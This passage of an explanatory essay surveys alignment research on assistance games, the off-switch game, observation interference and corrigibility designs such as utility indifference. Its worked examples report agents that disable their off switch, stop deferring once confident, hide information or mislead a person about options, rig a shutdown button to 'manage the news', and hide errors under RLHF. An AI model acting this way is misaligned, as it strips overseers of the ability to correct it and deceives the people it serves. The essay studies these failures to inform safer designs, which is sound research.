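Many people would say that the neutral question helped the woman find out what she cared about, whereas the AI in Bob's case changed what he cared about. The mathematics doesn't represent this difference. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story without changing any of the numbers can make an influence look welcome. The same scores might describe a good personal trainer if the AI were getting Bob used to exercise he disliked at first.

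A question helps someone discover a preference if it reveals something already true of her, such as how she would feel about cheap eggs once she knew how the hens lived. According to Alós-Ferrer and Granic, economists who study preference discovery hold that people learn their tastes only through experience. A question instead installs a preference if she holds it because of how the agent asked, and an equally fair question would have left her with a different one.

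An installed preference can last, so persistence doesn't show that someone held the preference before being asked. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, provided they had made the choice themselves. An installed preference can also survive an explanation of where it came from. In a 22-person experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, participants continued to give higher ratings to faces they had "chosen" even after learning that the choices had been random. So if the agent explains how it put its question and the woman stands by her answer, that is only weak evidence that she already had the preference.

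Even if people feel clearer after being asked, the questions may not be the cause. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people who repeatedly reported on their feelings in daily life became clearer about them over time. But the increase didn't depend on how often researchers asked, so it's less likely that the questions caused it.

Randomising the questions would be more informative. Researchers could ask one group about money first, another about animals first, and a third group nothing. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second put money first, the order decided the answer for at least 40% of people, and those answers can't just be discoveries. If the two groups agree, the questions may have revealed something stable, or both may have pushed people the same way. To help distinguish these possibilities, all three groups could try both kinds of food for a few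 weeks, learn the same facts about farming, and then choose with their own money. If the questions had only helped people discover their preferences sooner, the unasked group should end up making similar choices. If the questions had created preferences, a gap should remain, at least until the effect wore off.

Such an experiment measures a question's average effect, so it can't show whether one particular woman's new preference is her own. Her agent could at least ask beforehand whether she wants help thinking about the subject. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people's reward functions can score changes in their own values. The calculation would then include her view of the process.

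## Does sharing the person's unknown goal remove the reason to steer?

An assistance game assumes that the person has one fixed goal, which sets aside the problem of changing values. She knows the goal and the agent doesn't, but both get the same score, which depends on how well they achieve it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's.

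### A goal that only the person knows

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's reward function by watching her, and assumes that she behaves as if she were alone. In an assistance game, she knows the agent is learning from her, so she may benefit from teaching it. For example, she might wash one plate slowly by hand to show how she likes it done, even if the dishwasher would be quicker.

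Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that both players can end up worse off if the person behaves as she would on her own. The best strategies can include teaching by the person and active learning by the agent, so nobody has to program the questions in. In a 2020 experiment by Woodward and colleagues, neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways of asking and answering questions (cited in Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*).

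The score at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_A is the agent's action and θ is the person's goal, which is fixed before the game starts. The agent can change the situation and what the person says, but it can't change θ, so it gains nothing by getting a false answer. For example, if a robot's owner wanted dinner all along, getting her to say otherwise doesn't help the robot. If the agent treats the person's answers only as evidence about θ, its learning process is uninfluenceable.

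Finding the best strategies is hard except in small games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method. That system, also from 2025, assisted in a Minecraft environment with over 10^400 possible goals.

### The off-switch game

The same researchers studied an assistance game with a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An agent is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which covers any way of bypassing her, including disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting her decide whether to allow it or switch the agent off.

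Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent defers and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good. Deferring then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent defers.

Writing U for the action's value, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring to a perfect judge beats the best alternative by

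Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the advantage over switching itself off, and the second is the advantage over acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 4. Neither term can be negative, for the same reason that free information can't lower expected utility in Good's theorem. Even an agent that is 95% confident in the action defers, though it gains only 0.5 by deferring.

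The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose she errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring at 60% confidence is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting. At 95% confidence, it is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5, but acting is worth 9, so the agent acts without her.

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs one time in five |
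|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these stakes, the agent defers to the fallible judge only when its confidence is between 20% and 80%. Below 20% it switches itself off, and above 80% it acts. An agent certain of the action's value defers only to a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an agent should always defer. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

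### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error. From their formula, acting at once beats deferring if

P(good) × P(she rejects it | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she rejects it | bad) × average loss

At 95% confidence, the left side is 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4. The agent acts because it expects to lose more from her rejecting a good action than it would gain from her stopping a bad one.

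Approving bad actions, by contrast, gives the agent no reason to get around the person. If she never rejects a good action but approves half of the bad ones, deferring at 95% confidence is worth 9.25, so the agent still defers. If she approves everything, deferring is worth the same as acting. As the last section described, people who had answered an assistant's questions accepted more of its faulty recommendations. An agent may therefore keep deferring to someone who no longer catches its mistakes.

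Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. That would be a strange model if she had many options, but she has only two, so any mistake means picking the worse one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

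Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overrode it at random, as a lightning strike might. The first is what it gains because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her.

Keeping the agent very unsure makes it less useful, although one might read the formula as a reason to do so. In their simulations, the agent was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worsened its results, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

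### If the goal is whatever she says

Armstrong objects that an agent in such a game will still steer if its program defines the goal by what the person says or does. In the off-switch example, suppose the action is 60% likely to be good and the agent can pressure the person, a perfect judge, into approving it every time. If her goal is fixed, her approval under pressure carries no information and the action always goes ahead, so the agent gets 2 on average instead of the 6 it would get by asking honestly. If "good" means "she approved it", every approved action is worth 10, so the agent gets 10 by pressuring her and still only 6 by asking honestly.

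The reply, as in the debate about Cake or Death, is that an assistance game requires θ to be a fact that exists before the agent acts, with the person's behavior only as evidence for it, so the second agent isn't playing one. Both sides of that debate agree that it is very hard to specify how behavior depends on preferences.

The difference also affects what the agent lets the person see. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and both score 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that shares her goal therefore turns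 logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, citing Lang and colleagues (2024), who show that such training can give a model an incentive to hide error messages to get better feedback.

### Interfering with what the person sees

An agent that shares the person's goal may still keep information from her. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with the person's observations if it leaves her with less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons why an agent that wants exactly what she wants might do this.

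The agent may know something the person doesn't. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the agent can see which versions will work with her other software, and it can only remove versions from the list. It removes the incompatible ones so that whichever version she picks will work. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves hiding versions.

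This need disappears if the agent can send her messages, because it can show her the full list and tell her which versions work. Letting her send messages to the agent doesn't help, because she has nothing to tell it that would solve the problem. Emmons and colleagues also point out that if she knows the agent removes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Someone who doesn't know the agent's rule can't infer that the missing versions are incompatible.

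The second reason is that the agent may want to find out what the person prefers. Suppose she has to run a job on one of two computers, and the agent will later choose a computer for another of her jobs. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Both computers on offer now are CPU machines, so her choice will reveal only which brand she likes. But the agent can make one look like a GPU machine and see which she picks, to learn which type she prefers.

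Getting the first choice right is worth 1, and getting the second right is worth 10. If the agent starts at even odds about all her preferences and shows her the options truthfully, the two choices are worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If it misleads her, she has only an even chance of getting the brand she likes, but the agent learns what to choose next time, for an average total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The false display works like a question, because her response reveals her real preference, but the agent gets that information by deceiving her about the options.

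If she can tell the agent her preferences directly, it no longer needs to interfere to learn them. Emmons and colleagues prove this for a game with free messages in both directions, so the agent doesn't need to interfere to share its own private information either. Messages from the agent alone aren't enough, because it needs information from her. In principle she could also use her first choice as a code, picking the left-hand computer to mean "GPU", but a person who just picks the computer she likes best wouldn't do that.

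The proof assumes that communication takes nothing off the score. In the example, an honest question and answer would score 11 in total, minus the burden of asking. If that burden is more than 0.5, the trick scores higher. An agent that counts her time but not her interest in being told the truth could therefore prefer to deceive her rather than ask. Emmons and colleagues say their example is meant for cases where asking about every decision would be cumbersome.

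The third reason is that the person may make more mistakes when she knows more. Suppose she is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. As in the off-switch game, she errs more often when the settings are closer in value. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, for an average score of 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks wrongly about 2% of the time, which raises her average score to 3.93, so the agent withholds the manual.

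In this example, neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so a channel between them would carry no useful information. The table shows when each reason remains.

| Reason to interfere | If only she can send messages | If only the agent can send messages | If both can |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows something she doesn't | remains | removed | removed |
| The agent needs to learn her preferences | removed | remains | removed |
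| She makes more mistakes with fuller information | remains | remains | remains |

The third reason depends heavily on how people err. A real person might find it easier to choose when the manual tells her that little is at stake, but Emmons and colleagues didn't test this on people. They simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products and the agent can hide products from her. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that only she can see and one that the agent may be able to see. When the agent had no private information and she chose reasonably well, every product it hid lowered the score. Hiding products became more useful as the agent's private information increased. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which made the choice for her.

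In all three cases, the agent still wants an accurate picture of her goal, so it isn't steering in Armstrong's sense. But she would have good reason to object to some of these tactics, and a score that depends only on θ leaves out that objection unless θ includes a preference for honesty.

*The Oversight Game* reports a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both players have private information and the agent can ask for oversight, with a penalty for asking. If the agent asks only when it has seen a sign of danger, the person learns of the danger from the question and can stop it. If it asks regardless of what it has seen, she can't tell the two situations apart and has to respond to both in the same way. So an agent that asks about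 everything can make its questions less useful as warnings.

### When the agent has nothing more to learn from her

An agent that can predict the person's answer has less reason to ask. If she is a perfect judge and the agent knows from her messages exactly what she would say, it can do that without asking and still get 6. Unlike the agent in Cake or Death, it can't gain by ignoring its forecast, because her goal is the same whether or not she states it. But the forecast may be wrong. The off switch lets her catch mistakes the agent doesn't know it is making, and she doesn't get that chance if the agent relies on its forecast.

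Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If there are other sources, the agent might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide by itself.

Suppose the action is 60% likely to be good, the person errs one time in five, and her old messages would give the agent the right answer 95% of the time. Deferring at once is worth 4. Reading the messages and then deciding alone is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5. After reading them, the agent will be about 97% or 7% confident that the action is good, and both figures are outside the range in which it would defer to her. It also gains by disabling the switch first, since she might otherwise stop a good action by mistake.

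An agent defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision, so it loses that reason once it has taken in all the evidence it expects to get. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent may still be unsure of her goal, but if nothing she does would reduce its uncertainty, it will act on the average of the candidate goals, as if that average were its fixed reward function. Its uncertainty therefore protects her most at the start, and the protection weakens as it learns enough to act without her.

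Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly argues that agents uncertain of their goals will defer to a good enough human judge, but agents that treat their goals as settled won't. Some recent work doesn't rely on this uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and adds explicit requirements, such as shutting down on request and never disabling, hiding or pressing the switch. *The Oversight Game* studies when a person with limited time should step in, and its agent doesn't try to learn her reward function.

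### When the model of the person is wrong

The agent may also be confident for bad reasons. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that learn a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey an order they think is a mistake. A robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys less often than it should. Suppose a shopping agent's model covers only price, and a woman orders oat milk because dairy makes her ill. The agent sees no reason to pay more for oat milk, concludes she made a mistake, and buys cow's milk.

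A robot whose model includes irrelevant features instead obeys too often. Milli and colleagues found that it still does better for the person than a robot that always obeys. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. If the robot estimates her preferences by finding those that best explain her orders, it should nearly always obey her first order, since it has no other evidence. A robot that would disobey that order should therefore suspect its model and obey until it has a better one. The check is less useful for later orders, which even a robot with a good model may have reason to disobey.

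Milli and colleagues don't treat obedience as the final aim, because a robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better by deciding when to obey than by obeying blindly. But a robot with a bad model may be just as confident as one with a good model, so its confidence doesn't show whether it should override the person.

Forcing people to choose can produce another kind of error. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that someone who finds two options incomparable will look irrational to an agent that makes her choose. She might be unable to rank a lower food bill against better lives for hens, pick one when pressed, and pick the other a week later. In the off-switch game, an agent that thinks she often errs will defer to her less, even though she made no mistake. Letting her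 reply "I can't rank these" would avoid the problem, provided the agent's model can represent that answer.

### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little error it takes for a confident agent to stop deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% confident that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

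0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, so Rob then books without asking. He might get wrong answers through no fault of Alice's, either because he mishears her over a bad line or because she is deceiving herself about what she likes.

Rob still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, which implies that he should never refuse a free answer. Neth resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing listening from deferring. An agent that listens hears the answer and then chooses freely, while one that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". If ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says. An agent can therefore want to hear people's answers without letting people stop it.

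This matters because uncertainty about the goal was supposed to save designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. Neth argues that they now have to specify the agent's initial probabilities correctly, which may be just as hard. Rob's decision to book is reasonable if his 90% confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from badly chosen initial probabilities, he ignores Alice for no good reason.

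Benavoli and colleagues partly answer Neth's worry that people might mislead an agent for strategic reasons. In their signalling version of the game, the person first sends the agent examples of her preferences. They show that she has no incentive to lie, because the agent will use what it learns on her behalf. She can still make honest mistakes, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent will then remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best estimate. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but not sufficient, which agrees with Neth's example.

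Neth also argues that some agents would turn down even a free answer that they could later ignore. One reason is that designers might build an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for instance, an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. It values an option by starting from the worst outcome, then adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well.

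The earlier file assistant example shows how this can lead an agent to avoid an answer. Suppose the assistant uses the cube of each chance as the weight, is 80% confident that the owner wants the files deleted, and knows that she answers wrongly one time in ten. Archiving without asking is worth 6. If it asks and hears "delete", it will be about 97% confident, and deleting will be worth −40 + 0.973³ × 50, or about 6.1, so it will delete. Before it asks, though, asking carries a 2% chance of −40, a 26% chance of 6 and a 72% chance of 10, which is worth −40 + 0.98³ × 46 + 0.72³ × 4, or about 4.8. It therefore prefers to archive without asking, because the answer might lead it to take a risk that it now considers too great.

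Designers could avoid this by building an ordinary expected utility maximiser, but Neth points out that many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistants to be too. An expected utility maximiser can also turn down a free answer if it isn't certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. It has reason to be uncertain, because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for large problems and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth has proved elsewhere that if an agent assigns any chance to updating wrongly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information.

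## Which designs remove the gain from steering, and what do they cost?

A designer could try to stop an agent from steering people's answers by penalising leading questions, bribes and lies. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue against relying on penalties. (An agent is "corrigible" if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it.) A penalised agent still gains when people believe or say certain things, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for ways of influencing people, and several designs aim to do that.

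### Serving the answer she would have given

Armstrong and colleagues explain one design with an envelope. Suppose an agent has to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. It can't change the past, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put in a reward function of its own. Suppose instead that it has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put in its own reward function, but the agent learns nothing from that about what would otherwise have been there, so it gains nothing by doing it.

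This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy π₀, and the probability that R is the correct reward function in environment μ becomes

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

For each environment, the agent works out which reward function the original learning process would have given it if it had followed the default policy. The agent's actual policy isn't part of this calculation. Real answers help the agent find out which environment it is in, so it still has a reason to ask.

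The default determines whose answer counts. In the gridworld, the default was to ask the mother. If the default had been to ask nobody, each career would have kept a probability of one half in every environment, and the agent would have taken the money whatever its parents thought. Such a process is uninfluenceable, but the agent learns nothing from it.

An agent with this design has no motive to bias the answers, but it inherits any bias in the wording of the designer's default question. Suppose the shopping agent serves whatever the woman would have said if it had asked, "You want to keep the bills down, don't you?" In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 women who cared most about animals would have said "yes", and the agent would save money for all 60.

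The default doesn't have to be a good way to behave, because the agent never has to follow it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and guessing from appearance is right two thirds of the time. The robot gets 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 point whenever it asks for ID. A person makes a random check 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 point if the check finds that it made a mistake.

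For a customer who looks underage, giving a wristband is worth about 0.99 and refusing is worth 0, so the robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by rewarding the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked ID. Always checking would be a poor policy, with an expected score of −1, but using it as a hypothetical default makes the reward depend on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. Serving someone who looks underage is now worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot refuses.

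About a third of the customers the robot serves are still underage. It doesn't ask for ID because asking loses it a full point, while knowing a customer's age for certain would gain it only a third of a point. The design removes the robot's motive to hand out false wristbands, but the robot checks ID only when knowing the age is worth more than the points it loses by asking.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this method is not useful if people are meant to control the agent through their actual decisions. For example, if a bouncer removes an adult's wristband because the adult is drunk, the robot will keep serving him, since an ID check would have given him a wristband. For such cases, they propose making the reward depend on events that the agent can't affect and can't tell apart from the real decision, which in this example are a person's random ID checks. Once the real decision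 is certain, the agent follows it.

Someone also has to estimate what people would have said under the default policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that an agent can learn to do this if whatever produces people's answers works the same way in the real world and in the imagined one. That is plausible for one question about groceries, but less so for a household that has lived with a robot for five years, because hardly anything the family says now is clear evidence of what they would have said without it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

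### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Another approach lets people's actual words change the agent's values, but makes the agent indifferent to the change. It began with *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. The AI would try to take control of the detonator first, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened.

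*Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam. An agent's designer can pay it in utility instead. When a signal tells the agent to change from utility function u to utility function v, its overall utility U becomes

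U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + past constants

E(v | u→v) is the value of v the agent expects after the change, and E(u | u→u) is the value of u it would have expected without the change. The past constants are left over from earlier changes. Armstrong gives "without the change" a definite meaning by passing the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

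Suppose the shopping agent currently tries only to save money, and expects its shopping to be worth 3 by that standard. If the woman tells it to put animals first, it expects its shopping to be worth 1 by the new standard. Its utility then becomes v − 1 + 3, where v is what the shopping turns out to be worth by the new standard. This averages 3, the same as if she had said nothing. If the agent could get her to choose another goal, by which it expected its shopping to be worth 5, its utility would average 5 − 5 + 3 = 3. It therefore gains nothing by steering her towards either goal, or by stopping her from speaking.

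The formula has to subtract E(v | u→v), the expected value of the new function after the change. An earlier version subtracted the expected value of the old function after the change, as in the charity example. Suppose the new function is the old one minus 10. The agent's behavior wouldn't change, so the two expected values in the earlier version would cancel and leave the agent 10 points worse off, and it would resist the change for no good reason. If the new function were the old one plus 10, the agent would give up as many as 10 points to bring the change about.

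Indifference also removes the agent's reason to ask. If a question takes 0.1 off the score, asking is worth 2.9 and staying silent is worth 3, so the woman has to raise the subject herself. Unlike an agent that is unsure which goal is right, the indifferent agent has one goal at a time and doesn't consider that it might be wrong.

Until the woman changes its goal, the agent also plans as though she never will. Suppose it can save 2 points in today's sale or 3 in next week's, but not both, and she will change its goal tomorrow. It waits for next week's sale, but by then saving money is no longer its goal, so neither the old goal nor the new one benefits.

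It can also do lasting damage. Suppose a year's contract for cheap eggs saves an extra 0.01 points but rules out buying high-welfare food. With the contract, v is worth 0 after the change, and U averages 0 − 0 + 3.01 = 3.01. Without it, U averages 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. The agent signs, because the formula compensates it fully for any loss under its future goal. Armstrong accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires this.

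Soares and colleagues raise a similar objection about shutdown, a simple case in which the new utility function rewards the agent for stopping. They imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button would take even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, however bad it would be for the machines to keep running, because its compensation rises to cover the damage.

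Their other objection is that the agent may "manage the news". Suppose its normal utility function gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the coin is 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent gets the same amount as compensation if the button is pressed, so building the arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. A shopping agent with the same flaw could try to get the woman to change its goal whenever the shops had no bargains.

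Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating what would have happened might fix the coin problem. They think the machinery problem is harder, because compensation is central to the method. They say that the version of indifference proposed by Armstrong, who is one of them, avoids the machinery problem but still makes an agent take bad gambles, because the agent acts on what amount to false beliefs. Armstrong is less confident of this in his 2015 paper, where he lists failure to preserve the means of updating values among the remaining issues and suggests that a small change to the method might resolve them.

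A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objects that the agent won't resist changes to its values caused by a saboteur or an accident either. Armstrong replies that the agent is indifferent only to changes made in the ways its program specifies, such as through certain conversations with certain people. That helps only if the specification is good. If the specification accepts any message from the woman's account, the agent won't resist a change sent by someone who has stolen her password.

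Armstrong's *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* extends the method to several agents whose goals may change, but a commenter points out that an agent that joins later could upset the balance.

### Cutting the path from question to score

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show how an agent's actions affect the world and the agent's reward. If a path of arrows runs from an action through some variable to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the test for this incentive is whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its effect on the variable separately from its other effects. For an agent that takes answers at face value, a path runs from its question to the woman's answer, then to the reward function, and then to its score.

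Everitt and colleagues remove that path by making the reward depend on what the woman actually wants, so that her answers are only data about it, as in an assistance game. The researchers show that if three conditions hold, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. The answers must affect the world only through the agent, they must reveal nothing useful besides her goal, and the agent must not be rewarded for the answers themselves. The first condition would fail if, for example, her husband overheard her answer and changed what he cooked. The agent might then have a reason to steer her toward a particular answer because of its effect on dinner.

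Under this design the agent still has an incentive to ask, but its incentive to get information may be too strong. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates someone about her preferences. The design also depends on the response model, which describes how the person's answers relate to her true goal. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the goal and so can't learn the relationship from experience. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that doesn't describe answers the agent has tampered with.

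*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a different approach, in which the designer doesn't have to say what a good answer or preference would be. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would under some default action, and counts the action's other effects normally.

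In the simplest example, an agent is taking a path to an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push her into a river. An ordinary agent pushes her and gets 10. If the designer marks her position as delicate, the agent calculates as if she will stay where she is, so it finds no benefit in pushing her and goes the long way. If she ends up in the river for some other reason, such as a random action by the agent, it takes the short way. The agent can therefore still benefit from harm it did by accident.

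Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, so it could improve its results by making their tastes more predictable. When the researchers marked the users' preferences as delicate, those preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. They still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random, because removing an agent's reason to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", so that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

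If the designer marks the woman's answer as delicate and makes the neutral question the default, a face-value updater scores both the leading question and the neutral one as if she were answering the neutral one. It then has no reason to prefer the leading question, but no reason to avoid it either. If the leading question is slightly shorter, the agent may ask it and then act on her real answer, which is less reliable than her answer to the neutral question would have been. If the default is silence, the agent scores every question as if it would get no answer, so it doesn't ask.

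The calculation is hard outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that once an action has effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't isolate the effect along particular paths. The designer also needs a reliable diagram and a way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when that part is a belief. Choosing what to mark as delicate is both a technical and an ethical decision.

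### Letting a separate system ask

Designers could also leave the asking to a system that doesn't benefit from any particular answer. Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* comes closest to proposing this. It suggests making the agent indifferent to changes in its values and putting any wish to improve them in a separate, adjustable module. Armstrong concedes that adding a wish to learn would destroy the indifference, but he expects that designers could estimate the effect precisely.

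In a related idea, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Uesato and colleagues (2020), the person rates a different action from the one the agent took. If the agent's action distorts her judgment, the distortion doesn't specifically favor that action.

Using a separate asker might remove the gain from steering. In the shopping example, suppose the asker is scored on how much it reduces uncertainty about the woman's priority, and the shopper gets her answer afterwards. The asker has no stake in whether she says "saving money", so it doesn't try to get that answer. If it models her responses correctly, it chooses the neutral question, which provides 0.53 bits of information, over the leading one, which provides 0.14. Even if it takes answers at face value, it still chooses the neutral question, because it expects 1 bit from that question and only 0.77 from the leading one, to which it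 expects most women to say "yes".

But an asker that takes answers at face value is biased in another way, towards questions that split people evenly. A question so confusing that half the women say "yes" at random also scores 1 bit. Suppose 160 of the 200 women care most about money, and 74% of all the women answer "yes" to the neutral question. The asker scores that question at 0.83 bits, and could raise the score to 1 by pushing some women towards "no". So separation removes the motive to get the easier goal, but the asker still needs a good response model to avoid this bias.

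The asker also needs to know the shopper's options and what is at stake in each, because a system that only seeks information may ask about details that don't affect any decision, as the files example showed. Knowing the stakes is harmless if the asker isn't rewarded for how the shopping turns out. But if developers train both systems on the woman's satisfaction with her groceries, the asker again gains from answers that are easy to satisfy. The shopper may also influence her, for instance by filling the fridge with bargains before the asker speaks to her.

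As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published tests of a separate asker, counterfactual learning, or value-change indifference on language-model agents that ask people about their values. The evidence for these designs is mostly proofs and small simulations.

### Correcting the learning process itself

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This warning applies to all attempts to fix the target in advance. Suppose the shopping agent's rule is to ask the woman one neutral question about money and follow her answer for a year. She says money matters most. A month later, she reads a label, realises that the question didn't cover animals, and wants to change the rule.

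If her change counts, the agent scores 3 if she doesn't make it and 1 if she does. The agent can make that change less likely by choosing products with uninformative labels, so the process is riggable. If her change doesn't count, the agent gains nothing by hiding the labels, but she is stuck with the old rule. The designer could tell the agent to follow the changes she would have made under a default policy, but the agent would then have to predict corrections that nobody has thought of yet.

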